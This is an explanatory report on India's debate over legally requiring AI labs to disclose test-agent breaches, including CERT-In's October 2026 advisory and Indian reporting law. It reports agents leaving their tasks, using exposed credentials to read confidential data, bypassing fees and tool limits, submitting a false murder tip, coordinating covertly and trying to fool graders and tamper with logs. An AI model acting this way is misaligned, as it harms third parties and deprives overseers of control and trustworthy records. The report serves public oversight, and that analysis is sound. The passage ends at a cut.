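# India's debate over disclosure rules for AI labs after the October 2026 agent breaches

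## What did CERT-In report in October 2026?

On 15 October 2026 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) announced that AI agents under test had entered the live systems of Indian organisations and read confidential records. The organisations had not noticed the breaches, and CERT-In learned of them from the AI labs, which develop and test AI models. The announcement started an argument in India over whether the law should require labs to disclose such events or whether the country can keep relying on them to do so voluntarily.

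CERT-In, India's national agency for cyber incidents, receives and analyses reports of attacks, helps with the response and publishes warnings. It belongs to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY, or the IT ministry), which also makes much of India's policy on AI. Any new duty on labs would therefore probably come from the same ministry whose agency received the labs' reports.

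CERT-In had been warning about AI and hacking for half a year. On 26 April 2026, it issued an advisory saying that the most capable models could now find software flaws, write code to exploit them, and carry an attack through several stages with little human help, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026). On 25 May, CERT-In (2026) published a 38-page blueprint for how organisations could defend themselves. Both documents dealt with what AI might do to Indian networks, whereas the October report described events that had already happened.

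*Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, called CERT-In's account the first of its kind from Indian officials, following similar incidents in other countries. Goswamy (2026), writing for the Washington think tank CSIS in *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India's Cyberspace*, described it as the first cyber incident disclosed by India that an AI agent, rather than a human, carried out. Both descriptions concern disclosure, so they don't establish when an agent first entered an Indian system, and CERT-In gives no date.

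### Agents, and why labs let them onto the internet

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks rather than only answering questions. CERT-In's definition covers systems that can plan their own work, issue commands, use tools and act on the internet over long periods. When a user asks a chatbot for a supplier's registered address, it replies with an address. An agent given the same request may open a browser, search several sites, write a short program to sift the results and try another method if one fails, without anyone approving each step.

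In an evaluation, a lab gives a model tasks and records what it does, to measure its abilities or check its behaviour. Labs can run evaluations in a sealed environment with imitation websites and invented data, but they run some on the open internet because customers will use the agents there. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI labs, notes in a brief on agent security that developers are giving agents more tools and connecting them to a growing range of outside data sources. Imitation websites reproduce only part of that variety, so a lab that never tests on real ones learns less about what its agent will do when a page fails to load or a site refuses a request.

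CERT-In does not say what tasks the agents in the Indian cases had, but such tasks can be routine. In an Australian case that became public a few weeks before the Indian ones, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending in one part of Australia, according to a commentary in The Hindu that Deshmukh (2026) translated into Japanese in *オーストラリアに続きインドでも、AIエージェントによる不正アクセスが発覚*. Realistic tests are a problem because the databases and accounts an agent encounters on the open internet belong to people who never agreed to take part.

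### Two kinds of incident under one heading

In October 2026, CERT-In published its findings in *AI Agents as Attack Vectors*, an advisory (a technical warning notice) numbered CIAD-2026-0049 and rated critical, which is on its *Advisories* page. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) says the advisory covers agents that had strayed out of AI companies' safety tests and agents that criminals were running.

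The criminals, who were after money, attacked Indian organisations with publicly available AI tools made for offensive security work, which involves probing systems for ways in. CERT-In found many of these tools running on servers in several countries, often under new names. In the campaign it studied, attackers ran many agents in parallel for hours or days and cut the time between first entry and final damage from days to a few hours. Victims who fixed only part of the weakness suffered a second, larger attack within days.

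That campaign may well have done more harm than anything the labs' agents did, but it has little bearing on disclosure by labs. Criminals do not file reports, and the publisher of an open-source tool usually has nothing to report because it cannot see who is running the tool on a rented server abroad. CERT-In found the campaign by threat hunting, or searching networks for signs of intruders without waiting for an alarm. Better threat hunting is the obvious way to find the next such campaign.

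In the test runs, an identifiable company set the task, operated the agent and held the record of the agent's actions. That company could therefore report the access, and it did so in these cases.

### What the agents under test did

CERT-In reported that it had recently received "multiple voluntary disclosures" from AI model providers, its term for labs. The labs said that their models, while doing research and evaluation work on the internet, had gone beyond their assigned tasks and reached the live systems of Indian organisations, meaning systems used for actual business rather than testing. The models read business records that included personal data and confidential material.

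They got in with credentials (passwords or digital keys that prove a person's or program's right to enter) and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed. Some of these were in application settings or in public code repositories, where programmers share source code. In other cases, cloud service roles, the sets of permissions given to accounts on rented computing services, allowed far more than the accounts needed.

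CERT-In describes the root weaknesses in all the recent agent incidents as "conventional", and nothing in its account of the test runs suggests a novel hacking technique. TechCrunch contrasted the incidents with the July breach of the AI company Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents exploited software flaws. Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) relays TechCrunch's reading that the agents in India seem merely to have used access that had been left open. That makes the episodes less impressive as hacking, but CERT-In still classes the access as unauthorised throughout.

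The use of genuine credentials may also help explain why nobody noticed. An agent that presents one can look much like the employee or program it belongs to, so software that watches for forced entry has little to detect. CERT-In does not offer this explanation, but it fits the facts the agency gives.

CERT-In also wrote, of the incidents as a group, that AI had found and exploited such weaknesses faster, more exhaustively and at greater scale than human attackers. Its only measurement of speed, the fall from days to hours, comes from the criminal campaign. CERT-In gives no comparable figure for the labs' agents, which may not have worked at the same pace in the test runs.

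In the test runs alone, agents in separate operations worked out and used the same exposed credential. So at least one of these entries was not a fluke, since an agent starting afresh repeated it. CERT-In does not say how many times this happened or whether a single lab ran the operations. Either way, such a weakness stays open until the owner changes the credential, and an owner who has noticed nothing has no reason to change it. Stopping one run, or even one lab's whole test programme, leaves the credential available to the next agent or criminal.

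### How the cases came to light

CERT-In says at the top of its advisory that it learned of the incidents through the labs' disclosures, its own forensic analysis of suspicious activity, and its threat hunting. According to the detailed text, in every case involving an agent under evaluation, the lab reported the incident after an internal review. Some coverage blurred the three sources together, which made it seem that CERT-In had helped uncover the labs' cases. *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026), the news agency PTI's account in The New Indian Express, keeps the distinction clear.

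Press reports also differ on how many organisations failed to notice. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) quotes CERT-In as saying that most of the targeted companies were unaware of the breach. In the advisory, CERT-In says that "none" of the organisations noticed in the cases that labs disclosed.

In every case CERT-In counted, the affected organisation had missed the access, and CERT-In itself learned of it from the lab. But CERT-In counted only cases that labs had reported, so its finding cannot be used to estimate what share of all such entries goes undetected. Suppose an Indian company had spotted a stranger using one of its keys in August and shut the account. It would probably have logged an ordinary intrusion, because it had no way to tell that the stranger was a lab's test agent. The case would not appear on CERT-In's list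 unless the lab had also reported it. India knows only about the incidents of this kind that labs found in their reviews and chose to disclose.

### What CERT-In left out

The advisory is specific about weaknesses and vague about nearly everything else.

| Question | What CERT-In has made public |
|---|---|
| Which labs? | More than one; no names |
| Which organisations? | Indian organisations; no names or sectors |
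| How many cases? | "Multiple" disclosures; no count of cases, organisations or agents |
| When did the agents enter? | No dates; the disclosures themselves arrived "recently" |
| How many people's data did they read? | No figure |
| Did the agents change anything? | The advisory records reading; it does not say whether they altered systems |
| Do the affected organisations know? | Not stated |

CERT-In has not tied the Indian cases to OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company, as Kanchwala notes in the Free Press Journal article *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms’ Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission*. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that their models entered outside systems during tests in 2026, but those incidents abroad don't show whose agents were involved in India.

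CERT-In may have withheld the victims' names to protect companies that had not yet changed their exposed keys. It may also have wanted to avoid embarrassing the firms whose voluntary reports it depends on. Both motives are guesses, and neither does much to explain why CERT-In left out numbers and dates, which it could have given without identifying anyone.

The missing dates matter most for the argument about disclosure. Without them, nobody outside CERT-In and the labs can work out how long an agent had access, how long the lab took to discover it, or how long the lab then waited before reporting it. The public can't tell a lab that found the problem in a day and reported it the next from one that knew about it for three months before reporting. Without a count of those affected, the public also can't tell whether the breaches involved three companies with a few hundred customer records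 between them or thirty hospitals.

### What an advisory can and cannot require

The Indian law firm JSA (2026) traces CERT-In's power to publish advisories to section 70B of the Information Technology Act, which allows the agency to issue both directions and softer instruments such as guidelines, advisories and white papers. Directions bind the people they address, and CERT-In used them in April 2022 to require incident reporting. An advisory creates no such duty. CERT-In can use one to describe a threat, recommend precautions and ask for cooperation, but not to fine a lab that ignores the request. In wording typical of these documents, CERT-In's May blueprint says that organisations are "encouraged to implement" the recommendations, with allowance for their own risks.

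The October advisory makes recommendations to two audiences. According to Kanchwala's summary, CERT-In recommends that AI developers and research teams keep test environments separate from live systems and restrict their network access. The Hindu's commentary, in Deshmukh's translation, gives a stricter version, in which outgoing connections are blocked unless someone has specifically allowed them. Tests should use fake credentials. Labs should also stop their agents from reusing third parties' credentials, which directly addresses the repeated use of one key.

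CERT-In also asks labs to give each run of an agent its own short-lived identity and to keep logs that nobody can alter undetected. These measures matter because the disclosed cases surfaced only because labs reviewed what their agents had done. A lab with poor logs might find nothing to disclose, or might find an incident but be unable to identify who was affected. Finally, CERT-In asks labs to promptly notify it and the affected organisations.

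The advice to businesses is mostly about closing the gaps the agents used. They should search their code and settings for exposed credentials, replace any compromised keys, remove applications they no longer need and limit cloud permissions to what each account needs. An organisation that confirms unauthorised access should treat its systems as compromised until a forensic examination clears them. But it must first know about the access, and none of the organisations in the disclosed cases had discovered it on its own. This last step therefore depends on labs following the advice given to them, which the advisory alone does not require them to do.

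## How do AI labs disclose such breaches now?

In a voluntary disclosure, an AI lab reports an incident to an authority or the affected organisation without treating the report as a legal duty. The process begins when an agent does something outside its task. The lab's logs record the action, and a person or program later reviews them. If the review finds the action, someone at the lab judges whether it warrants a report. The lab then chooses whom to tell, when, and how much to reveal. The process can stall or end at any of these steps, usually without anyone outside the lab knowing.

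CERT-In has published no dates for the Indian cases, so we can't tell from them how long each step takes. OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about several 2026 incidents outside India.

### From the agent's action to the lab's discovery

The log of an agent's run, often called a transcript, records the commands the agent issued and the responses it received. A lab that keeps full transcripts can reconstruct a break-in months later, but only if someone reviews them.

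On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its Claude models had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents by 24 July. Claude had broken into the live systems of three organisations while attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to penetrate a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In the most serious incident, it took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

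The earliest of these break-ins dated from April, so the evidence had been in the company's records for about three months. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, had believed that the test machines had no internet connection, and a lab that believes this has little reason to search its logs for damage outside the test. Anthropic conceded that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner. In a letter on Rep. Casar's website, some members of the US Congress pointed out that Anthropic had begun its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

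Anthropic's July search also missed a fourth break-in, from January, as the company reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had used an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The break-in came to light in August, about seven months after it happened, because Anthropic was assembling files for an outside review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and came across transcripts that the search had passed over.

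Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, since it shows that the method can catch cases like those Anthropic already knew about. But the other 98% of the transcripts got only the first pass, and the second pass relied on a Claude model to judge the conduct of Claude models.

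Sometimes another organisation runs the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published its account on 4 August, before Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October.

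### What the first Hugging Face announcement left out

OpenAI dates the Hugging Face incident to 7–13 July and announced it eight days after that period ended. It is less clear how the break-in came to light. Anthropic listed its proactive search of the logs and the victims' failure to notice among the differences between its own cases and OpenAI's. This suggests something other than a routine log review exposed the Hugging Face break-in.

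According to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), OpenAI's own later report mostly matched what its staff had already told the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI also let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spend a total of six days on its premises. They found that about 1,200 agents, each running in a separate test environment, had been using an unsanctioned message board. Willison thought the number of agents was the biggest revelation in their report. The public learned that number about five weeks after OpenAI's first announcement.

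*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents spent days trying to trick the program that scored their test into accepting cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. If an agent can alter the record of its own run, a later reviewer may find nothing wrong. Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal evidence in its four break-ins.

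OpenAI set the dates of the incident, and the investigators concentrated on that week. METR states in its note on redactions, reproduced in beSpacific (2026), that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the report's conclusions, except where the report flags it. But that assurance applies to what the investigators examined, and they had little time to look at what the agents did before or after that week.

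### Deciding what to report, and to whom

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a further batch of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Most came from the review that OpenAI's announcement had prompted in July. According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), the review started with cybersecurity tests in which internet access should have been off, then expanded to other runs where Claude could have reached the internet, including tests that allow access on purpose. Anthropic first looked for incidents as severe as the break-ins it had already reported, found none, and moved on to lesser ones.

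In some of these lesser cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or submitted sensitive forms on real websites. In others, it bypassed a fee or an access token to get data, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Another lab might have reviewed the same transcripts, judged the harm minor, and reported nothing.

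Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases involving US federal, state and local agencies, and it notified each agency. It withheld the names of nearly all the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That precaution was sensible, but it doesn't explain why, as Rijo points out, Anthropic gave no count of incidents or of transcripts reviewed and did not say in what share of runs Claude had behaved this way. Ten weeks earlier, in July, the company had been far more exact, even reporting that 15 computers had downloaded and run a malicious software package that Claude had published. It could give much less detail this time because no outside standard sets what a disclosure must contain.

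Press reports supplied some of the missing details. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, identifies one agency as the State Department, which received 20 incomplete visa applications from Anthropic's agents in May and August after practice environments failed to load. The public therefore learned of the May applications about five months later.

By the end of August, Anthropic had a program to detect agents that tried to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gained internet access. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In October, the company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked reliably. It is also changing how it trains Claude, because in most of the October cases the model had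 worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic is continuing its review, which now covers lower-risk transcripts and the company's own everyday use of Claude, and plans to report any new cases it finds.

According to Cross, a White House task force responded by telling AI companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately, and called this "not optional".

### The false tip in Philadelphia

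In one of the October cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Claude wrote that it might have information about a murder and recalled seeing "someone matching the description in the area", according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It left the name and contact fields blank.

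| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the false tip. It ends up marked as spam, and nobody forwards it to the police. |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review of transcripts, starting with cybersecurity tests. |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its report on the first three break-ins. |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes its report on the fourth break-in and the wider search. |
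| 7 October | Anthropic tells the Philadelphia police, who find the tip in the website's records. |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report on the lesser cases. The police issue a statement of their own. |

The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic contacted them 81 days later, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The department complained that Anthropic had not informed it for months, Landymore reported in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). The department said in its statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

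The story gives no date for Anthropic's discovery of the tip, which leaves two possible explanations for the 81 days. Anthropic may have found the tip in early October and told the police almost at once, in which case the review caused the delay. Or it may have known for weeks and withheld the news until its report was nearly ready. The order of the search makes the first explanation plausible, because a spam tip would rank well below a break-in. The timing of the call somewhat supports the second. When Anthropic notified the police on Wednesday 7 October, it said it planned to publish that Friday, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

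The police and Anthropic also judged the seriousness of the event differently. Anthropic classed the tip among cases of minimal impact, and it did not damage an investigation. But the tip was an invented witness account in a murder case, and only the spam label kept it from the police. A lab that judges severity by its own standards may give low priority to an incident that the affected organisation would want to hear about that day.

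### What the labs have said about India

No lab, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, appears to have said publicly that it notified CERT-In or an Indian organisation. Anthropic said in September that it had notified everyone affected by its four break-ins, but it named no countries in its July account of the first three.

The internal reviews behind the Indian cases may be part of the log searches that began in July, when Anthropic publicly encouraged other labs to check their records too, but without dates this is only a guess. The public could compare the lab's account of the Philadelphia case with the police account, but for the Indian cases it has only CERT-In's summary of what unnamed labs told the agency.

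### What disclosure achieved, and what nobody outside can check

Voluntary disclosure did some good in these cases. Anthropic contacted the three organisations about its July findings three days after identifying the incidents. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions, and they could start repairs with its help. OpenAI's announcement led directly to Anthropic's search, without which the April break-in might still be unnoticed. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

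Outsiders are much less able to check whether a lab has told the whole story. In a first letter, members of Congress asked Anthropic to release its logs and supply a detailed timeline by 24 August (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In a follow-up, they complained that the company had not provided the information they requested. Anthropic has released one transcript, of the run in which Claude published the malicious package. It said in July that it was temporarily holding back others to protect the affected organisations.

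METR wants labs to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the lab's own investigation. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. These include agent misbehavior of any kind, and no separate count of break-ins exists. A lab that has published nothing may have searched carefully and found no break-ins, searched badly, never searched, or found a break-in and not disclosed it.

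The affected organisations can't make up for missing disclosures either, even when they hold the evidence. The false tip was in the Philadelphia website's records for 81 days, but the police could not tell from it that an AI model had written it.

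## Does Indian law already require a lab to report?

Since 2022, Indian law has given companies six hours to report unauthorised access to computer systems. Read literally, the rule covers an AI lab that finds such access in its own logs. It applies much less clearly to a foreign lab, or to a company that caused the intrusion rather than suffered it. CERT-In described the labs' reports in October 2026 as voluntary.

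CERT-In has issued binding directions under the Information Technology Act 2000 and has also published answers to frequently asked questions (FAQs). The answers show how the agency interprets its own rules, but it warns that they are "not a legal document". Law firms' commentaries are not binding, but they help show where lawyers disagree.

### What the 2022 Directions require

Section 70B of the Act lets CERT-In demand information from, and give directions to, companies, data centres, service providers and "any other person". CERT-In issued its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* on 28 April 2022, and they took effect 60 days later.

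The reporting duty in these 2022 Directions applies to service providers, intermediaries (companies that carry or host other people's data), data centres, government organisations and any "body corporate". The Act defines a body corporate as any company, including firms and other associations engaged in commercial or professional activities. Most AI labs are companies, so they meet this definition. It is less clear that a foreign government's testing body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, does.

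The Directions list 20 types of reportable incident, including data breaches and unauthorised access to IT systems or data. According to CERT-In's *FAQs on Cyber Security Directions* (2022), unauthorised access may involve weak credentials or poor security controls, which is close to what the agency found in the October cases. The FAQs define a data breach as information "stolen or taken" from a system without the owner's knowledge or authorisation. An agent that only reads customer records may meet this definition, because a full transcript of the run contains whatever the agent read, so the lab ends up with a copy.

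The entry on artificial intelligence has limited relevance to the October cases, because it covers attacks and suspicious activity affecting AI systems, and in those cases the AI was the intruder. The FAQs give the example of someone feeding a model deceptive data to make it malfunction. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide by Indian lawyers, describes the duty more broadly, saying that companies must report AI-related cybersecurity incidents within six hours. The difference hardly matters here, because unauthorised access is reportable whether a person or a program gains it.

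Before 2022, companies only had to report incidents within a "reasonable time", according to Hunton's *India to Require Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Within Six Hours*. The six-hour deadline runs from when a company notices an incident or is told about it. According to the FAQs, this applies even when the incident has gone undetected for a long time, so a lab that finds a seven-month-old break-in still has six hours to report it. The deadline can speed up the report, but it gives a lab no reason to search its logs sooner.

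Neither document explains what counts as noticing. The FAQs define a cyber security incident as a "real or suspected" adverse event, so a lab can't wait until it is certain. But a first pass like Anthropic's can flag millions of transcripts, and treating each flag as a discovery would be absurd. It makes more sense to count from when a reviewer sees that an agent probably entered someone else's system. However, Anthropic used Claude as the reviewer, and the Directions leave open whether a company has noticed an incident when its software detects it or only when an employee reads the result.

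CERT-In does not expect a full account within six hours. The FAQs let a company report what it knows and send the rest within a reasonable time. They also confine the deadline to certain incidents:

- severe attacks on public information infrastructure
- data breaches and leaks
- large-scale or frequent intrusions
- incidents that affect people's safety

The Directions contain no such filter. A lab whose agent logged in to an Indian server and read nothing could cite the FAQs to justify taking longer to report, but a court might apply the Directions as written.

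Companies must also keep logs of all their computer systems for a rolling 180 days. The Directions require these logs to stay within Indian jurisdiction, but in the FAQs CERT-In allows storage abroad if the company can produce the logs within a reasonable time. The 180-day period is long enough for many late discoveries, but not all. If the victim of Anthropic's January break-in had been an Indian company, it could lawfully have deleted its logs from January before Anthropic found the intrusion in August.

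A company that disobeys the Directions commits an offence punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine of up to one crore (10 million) rupees, or both, according to the amended text in MeitY's *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment* (2023). One crore rupees is about $109,000 at the exchange rate Chambers uses. The maximum fine was one lakh (100,000) rupees until 30 November 2023, the date MeitY (2023) set for the increase. The prison term did not change. The exact maximum may have changed since, because Parliament passed another penalties law in 2026, amending 79 central Acts, and a general rule raises some fines by 10%, as TaxGuru explains.

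CERT-In has promised in the FAQs to use the penalty reasonably, and only when a company has deliberately failed to comply. It also controls whether a company is prosecuted, because section 70B lets a court hear such a case only after a complaint from an officer CERT-In has authorised. A lab that reported late but in good faith would therefore run little risk of being penalised in practice.

### Does the duty reach a lab with no office in India?

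Section 1 of the Act, as reproduced in Indian Kanoon's *Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000), extends the Act to offences and contraventions that any person commits outside India. Section 75 adds the condition that the conduct that makes up the offence must involve a computer, computer system or network located in India, according to Indian Kanoon's *Section 75 in The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000).

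Section 75 refers to where the computer is, and doesn't mention the nationality of its owner or of the people whose data it holds. An agent that enters a server in Mumbai clearly meets that condition, wherever the lab is. It is less clear whether the condition is met if an Indian company rents its server from a cloud provider in Singapore. Some of the October cases involved cloud accounts, and CERT-In has not said where the machines were.

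A failure to report is harder to bring within section 75. The offence would be a California company's failure to notify New Delhi, and the section's wording leaves open whether that involves an Indian computer. A prosecutor could argue that it does because the failure concerns a break-in to one. The lab could reply that staying silent did nothing to any Indian computer, and that the break-in is a separate matter with its own penalties.

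When asked whether the Directions apply to foreign firms with Indian customers, CERT-In cited sections 1 and 75 and said the Directions apply to "any entity whatsoever" in the matter of cyber incidents. CERT-In made this broad claim in a document that, by its own account, changes nothing in the Act, so the claim is much better evidence of what the agency would argue than of what a court would decide.

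Lawyers have read the answer differently. Linklaters' *India new and onerous cyber security framework and breach reporting obligations* reads it as applying the Directions to foreign companies that serve Indian customers. Chambers says the Directions may also extend to foreign entities when an incident affects Indian digital infrastructure. Both readings would cover a lab that sells chatbot subscriptions in India, but only Chambers' broader reading could cover a lab with no Indian customers whose agent had read the same records.

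A lab with no office in India may still have to report. The FAQs require companies that offer services to users in India to name a contact person for CERT-In, and Khaitan & Co's *Decoding the new CERT-In Directions* points out that this duty doesn't depend on a physical presence. An office matters more for enforcement. Mondaq's *Cyber Laws in India* argues that the Act's reach abroad has little effect unless other countries recognise Indian orders and cooperate with them. CERT-In could probably put pressure on a lab with a large Indian business, but it would need a foreign government's help against a lab with no staff, assets or customers in India.

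### Must a lab report an intrusion that it caused?

Suppose the Directions do reach the lab. They were written mainly with victims in mind, and the lab is the intruder.

The wording suggests that a lab must report. A body corporate must report listed incidents that it notices, and nothing in the clause limits this to incidents on its own systems. In its FAQs, CERT-In discusses an attack on an outsourcing company's servers that compromises another business's data. It says that "any entity which notices" the incident must report it, and that nobody can transfer the duty by contract. The duty also overrides confidentiality clauses. If this answer applies to AI tests, outside contractors such as Anthropic's contractor Irregular would also have to report any intrusion into an Indian system that they noticed, whatever their contracts said.

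There is also a decent argument that a lab does not have to report. The question about outsourcing concerned which of several affected parties should report. Elsewhere in the FAQs, CERT-In describes mandatory reporting under its 2013 rules as a duty of organisations "affected by cyber security incidents", a phrase that does not naturally describe an organisation that carried one out. Taken literally, "any entity which notices" would also oblige a newspaper company to report every hack its journalists came across. A court would probably look for some limit, and the natural one is that a company must report only what happens to its own systems or data.

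Even so, a lab is much more closely connected to the incident than a newspaper is. It ran the agent, it holds the record, and it may be the only organisation that knows what happened. According to their preamble, the Directions are meant to get CERT-In information that it needs for its investigations and often can't obtain. Exempting a lab that holds this information would defeat that purpose. The better reading is therefore that the lab must report, though its lawyers could advise otherwise in good faith.

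A lab might also object that the law cannot force it to incriminate itself. The Indian Constitution's protection against self-incrimination would be of little help to a lab that had not yet been accused, because it covers a person "accused of any offence".

CERT-In's own wording is slight evidence that the labs had no legal duty to report. In its October advisory, the agency called their reports voluntary disclosures and did not mention the 2022 Directions when describing them. If it thought the labs were legally required to report within six hours, it could easily have said so there. But the wording may have been a courtesy to companies whose cooperation it wanted, and an agency can't cancel a legal duty by calling a report voluntary.

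CERT-In has a firmer power once it knows about an incident. It can order a company to hand over information in a set format by a set time, and disobeying the order carries the same penalty as failing to report. Section 70B extends to "any other person", so the power applies whether the company was the victim or the intruder, although the difficulty about foreign companies remains. CERT-In could have used this power to obtain the dates and transcripts behind the October cases, but it hasn't said whether it did. The power is useless against a lab that has disclosed nothing, because CERT-In wouldn't know what to ask for.

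### Unauthorised access and the problem of intent

Two other sections of the Act cover the break-in itself, not the reporting of it. Section 43 makes a person liable to pay compensation for accessing a computer, or copying data from it, without permission from its owner or the person in charge of it. Section 66, as amended by The Gazette of India's *Information Technology (Amendment) Act, 2008* (2008), makes the same acts a crime if done "dishonestly or fraudulently". The punishment is up to three years in prison, a fine of up to five lakh (500,000) rupees, or both.

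Section 43 doesn't require a guilty mind, so the main question is whether the lab "accessed" the computer when its agent did. It would be a weak defence to argue that the agent had gone beyond its task and that no employee chose to enter the system, because the lab started the run and gave the agent its tools and internet connection. The access also needed the owner's permission, and a key left in a public code repository hardly amounts to that. Section 11 of the Act attributes an electronic message to a person whose automated system sent it. That rule doesn't govern break-ins, but it shows that under the Act, people can already be answerable for some of what their programs do.

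The provisions that MeitY sets out allow an affected organisation to claim compensation of up to five crore rupees (about $540,000) before a government adjudicating officer. Larger claims must go to court. The organisation would have to show damage, most likely the cost of the forensic examination that CERT-In recommends.

Section 66 is much harder to apply. In Indian criminal law, acting dishonestly means intending to cause wrongful gain to one person or wrongful loss to another, and acting fraudulently means intending to defraud. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't have criminal intent. A company can have it through the people who control it, as India's Supreme Court held in *Iridium India Telecom v. Motorola* (2010). In an ordinary test run, though, those people wanted to measure a model's abilities. They may have been careless about its internet access, but that would not make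 them dishonest.

The agent's transcript might contain a plan to use somebody else's password and its reasons for doing so. Such a plan would be strong evidence against a human employee who wrote it, but it would be weak evidence of what the lab's engineers intended, especially if they first read it two months later. The case against a lab would be stronger if its staff had known that agents were using a particular stolen key and let the runs continue, or had found the customer records and used them.

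The Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires its members to criminalise intentional access "without right" and lets them limit the offence to access with dishonest intent, according to a Council of Europe comparison of the treaty with Indian law. India's section 66 includes that limit. But even without it, the treaty's offence covers only intentional access, and an engineer who didn't know that the agent would leave its test did not intend it to.

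The Act is stricter about systems that the government has designated as protected, for example in power or banking. Accessing one in breach of the rules, or trying to, carries up to ten years in prison, and Chambers's description of the offence mentions no requirement of dishonesty. A court might still require some guilty knowledge before imprisoning anyone. But a lab whose agent got into a power grid's control system would face far more legal danger than one whose agent read a shop's customer list.

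Sections 43 and 66 don't require anyone to report an intrusion. They may even discourage it, because a lab that reports one to CERT-In supplies the facts for a claim against itself, and the 2022 Directions give it no immunity for reporting.

### The data protection law

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (DPDP Act) imposes reporting duties, separate from CERT-In's, on the "data fiduciary", the organisation that decides why and how to process people's personal data. If an agent reads a shop's customer records without authorisation, the shop is the data fiduciary and must report the breach.

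Rule 7 of the 2025 rules made under the Act covers breach reporting. A data fiduciary that becomes aware of a breach must tell each affected person clearly and plainly, according to the official text in DPDP Wiki's *Rule 7* (2025). Mondaq's *A Closer Look at the DPDP Rules 2025* says the fiduciary must inform those people and the Data Protection Board, the new regulator, "without delay", and then send the Board a detailed report within 72 hours, unless the Board allows more time. There is no minimum level of harm, so a breach must be reported even if it affects only one customer's record.

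None of this is in force yet. The government is phasing in the rules, and Rule 7 takes effect eighteen months after publication, according to the clause reproduced in Mondaq's *From Draft to Reality*.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Rules setting up the Data Protection Board |
| 13 November 2026 | Rules on consent managers, which handle people's permissions for the use of their data |
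| 13 May 2027 | Duties to protect personal data and to report breaches of it |

Hogan Lovells' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force* gives these dates. The Board therefore already existed when CERT-In published its October advisory, but nobody had a duty to report breaches to it. From May 2027, the Act's schedule allows penalties of up to 250 crore rupees, about $27 million, for failing to protect data and up to 200 crore for failing to give notice of a breach. Until then, companies remain under data security rules from 2011, which require reasonable protection for sensitive personal data but impose no general duty to tell the people affected by a breach.

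A foreign lab will probably not have duties under the DPDP Act in a case like this, even after May 2027. Baker McKenzie's *Territorial Scope* explains that the Act applies to organisations outside India when their processing is connected with services they offer to people in India. Testing an agent is not a service to the customers of an Indian shop, even if the lab separately sells a chatbot to some of them.

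There are two arguments that the Act does cover the lab. First, the Act also covers processing within India, and an agent that queries a server in Mumbai arguably does some processing there. Second, once the lab has copied the customer records into its logs, it decides how long to keep them and who may see them, which looks like the role of a data fiduciary. Both arguments have some merit, but they would stretch a law written for organisations that collect people's data in the course of their business. It may well be that the Act requires only the shop that left its key exposed to report the breach, and not the lab.

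### A break-in found 60 days later

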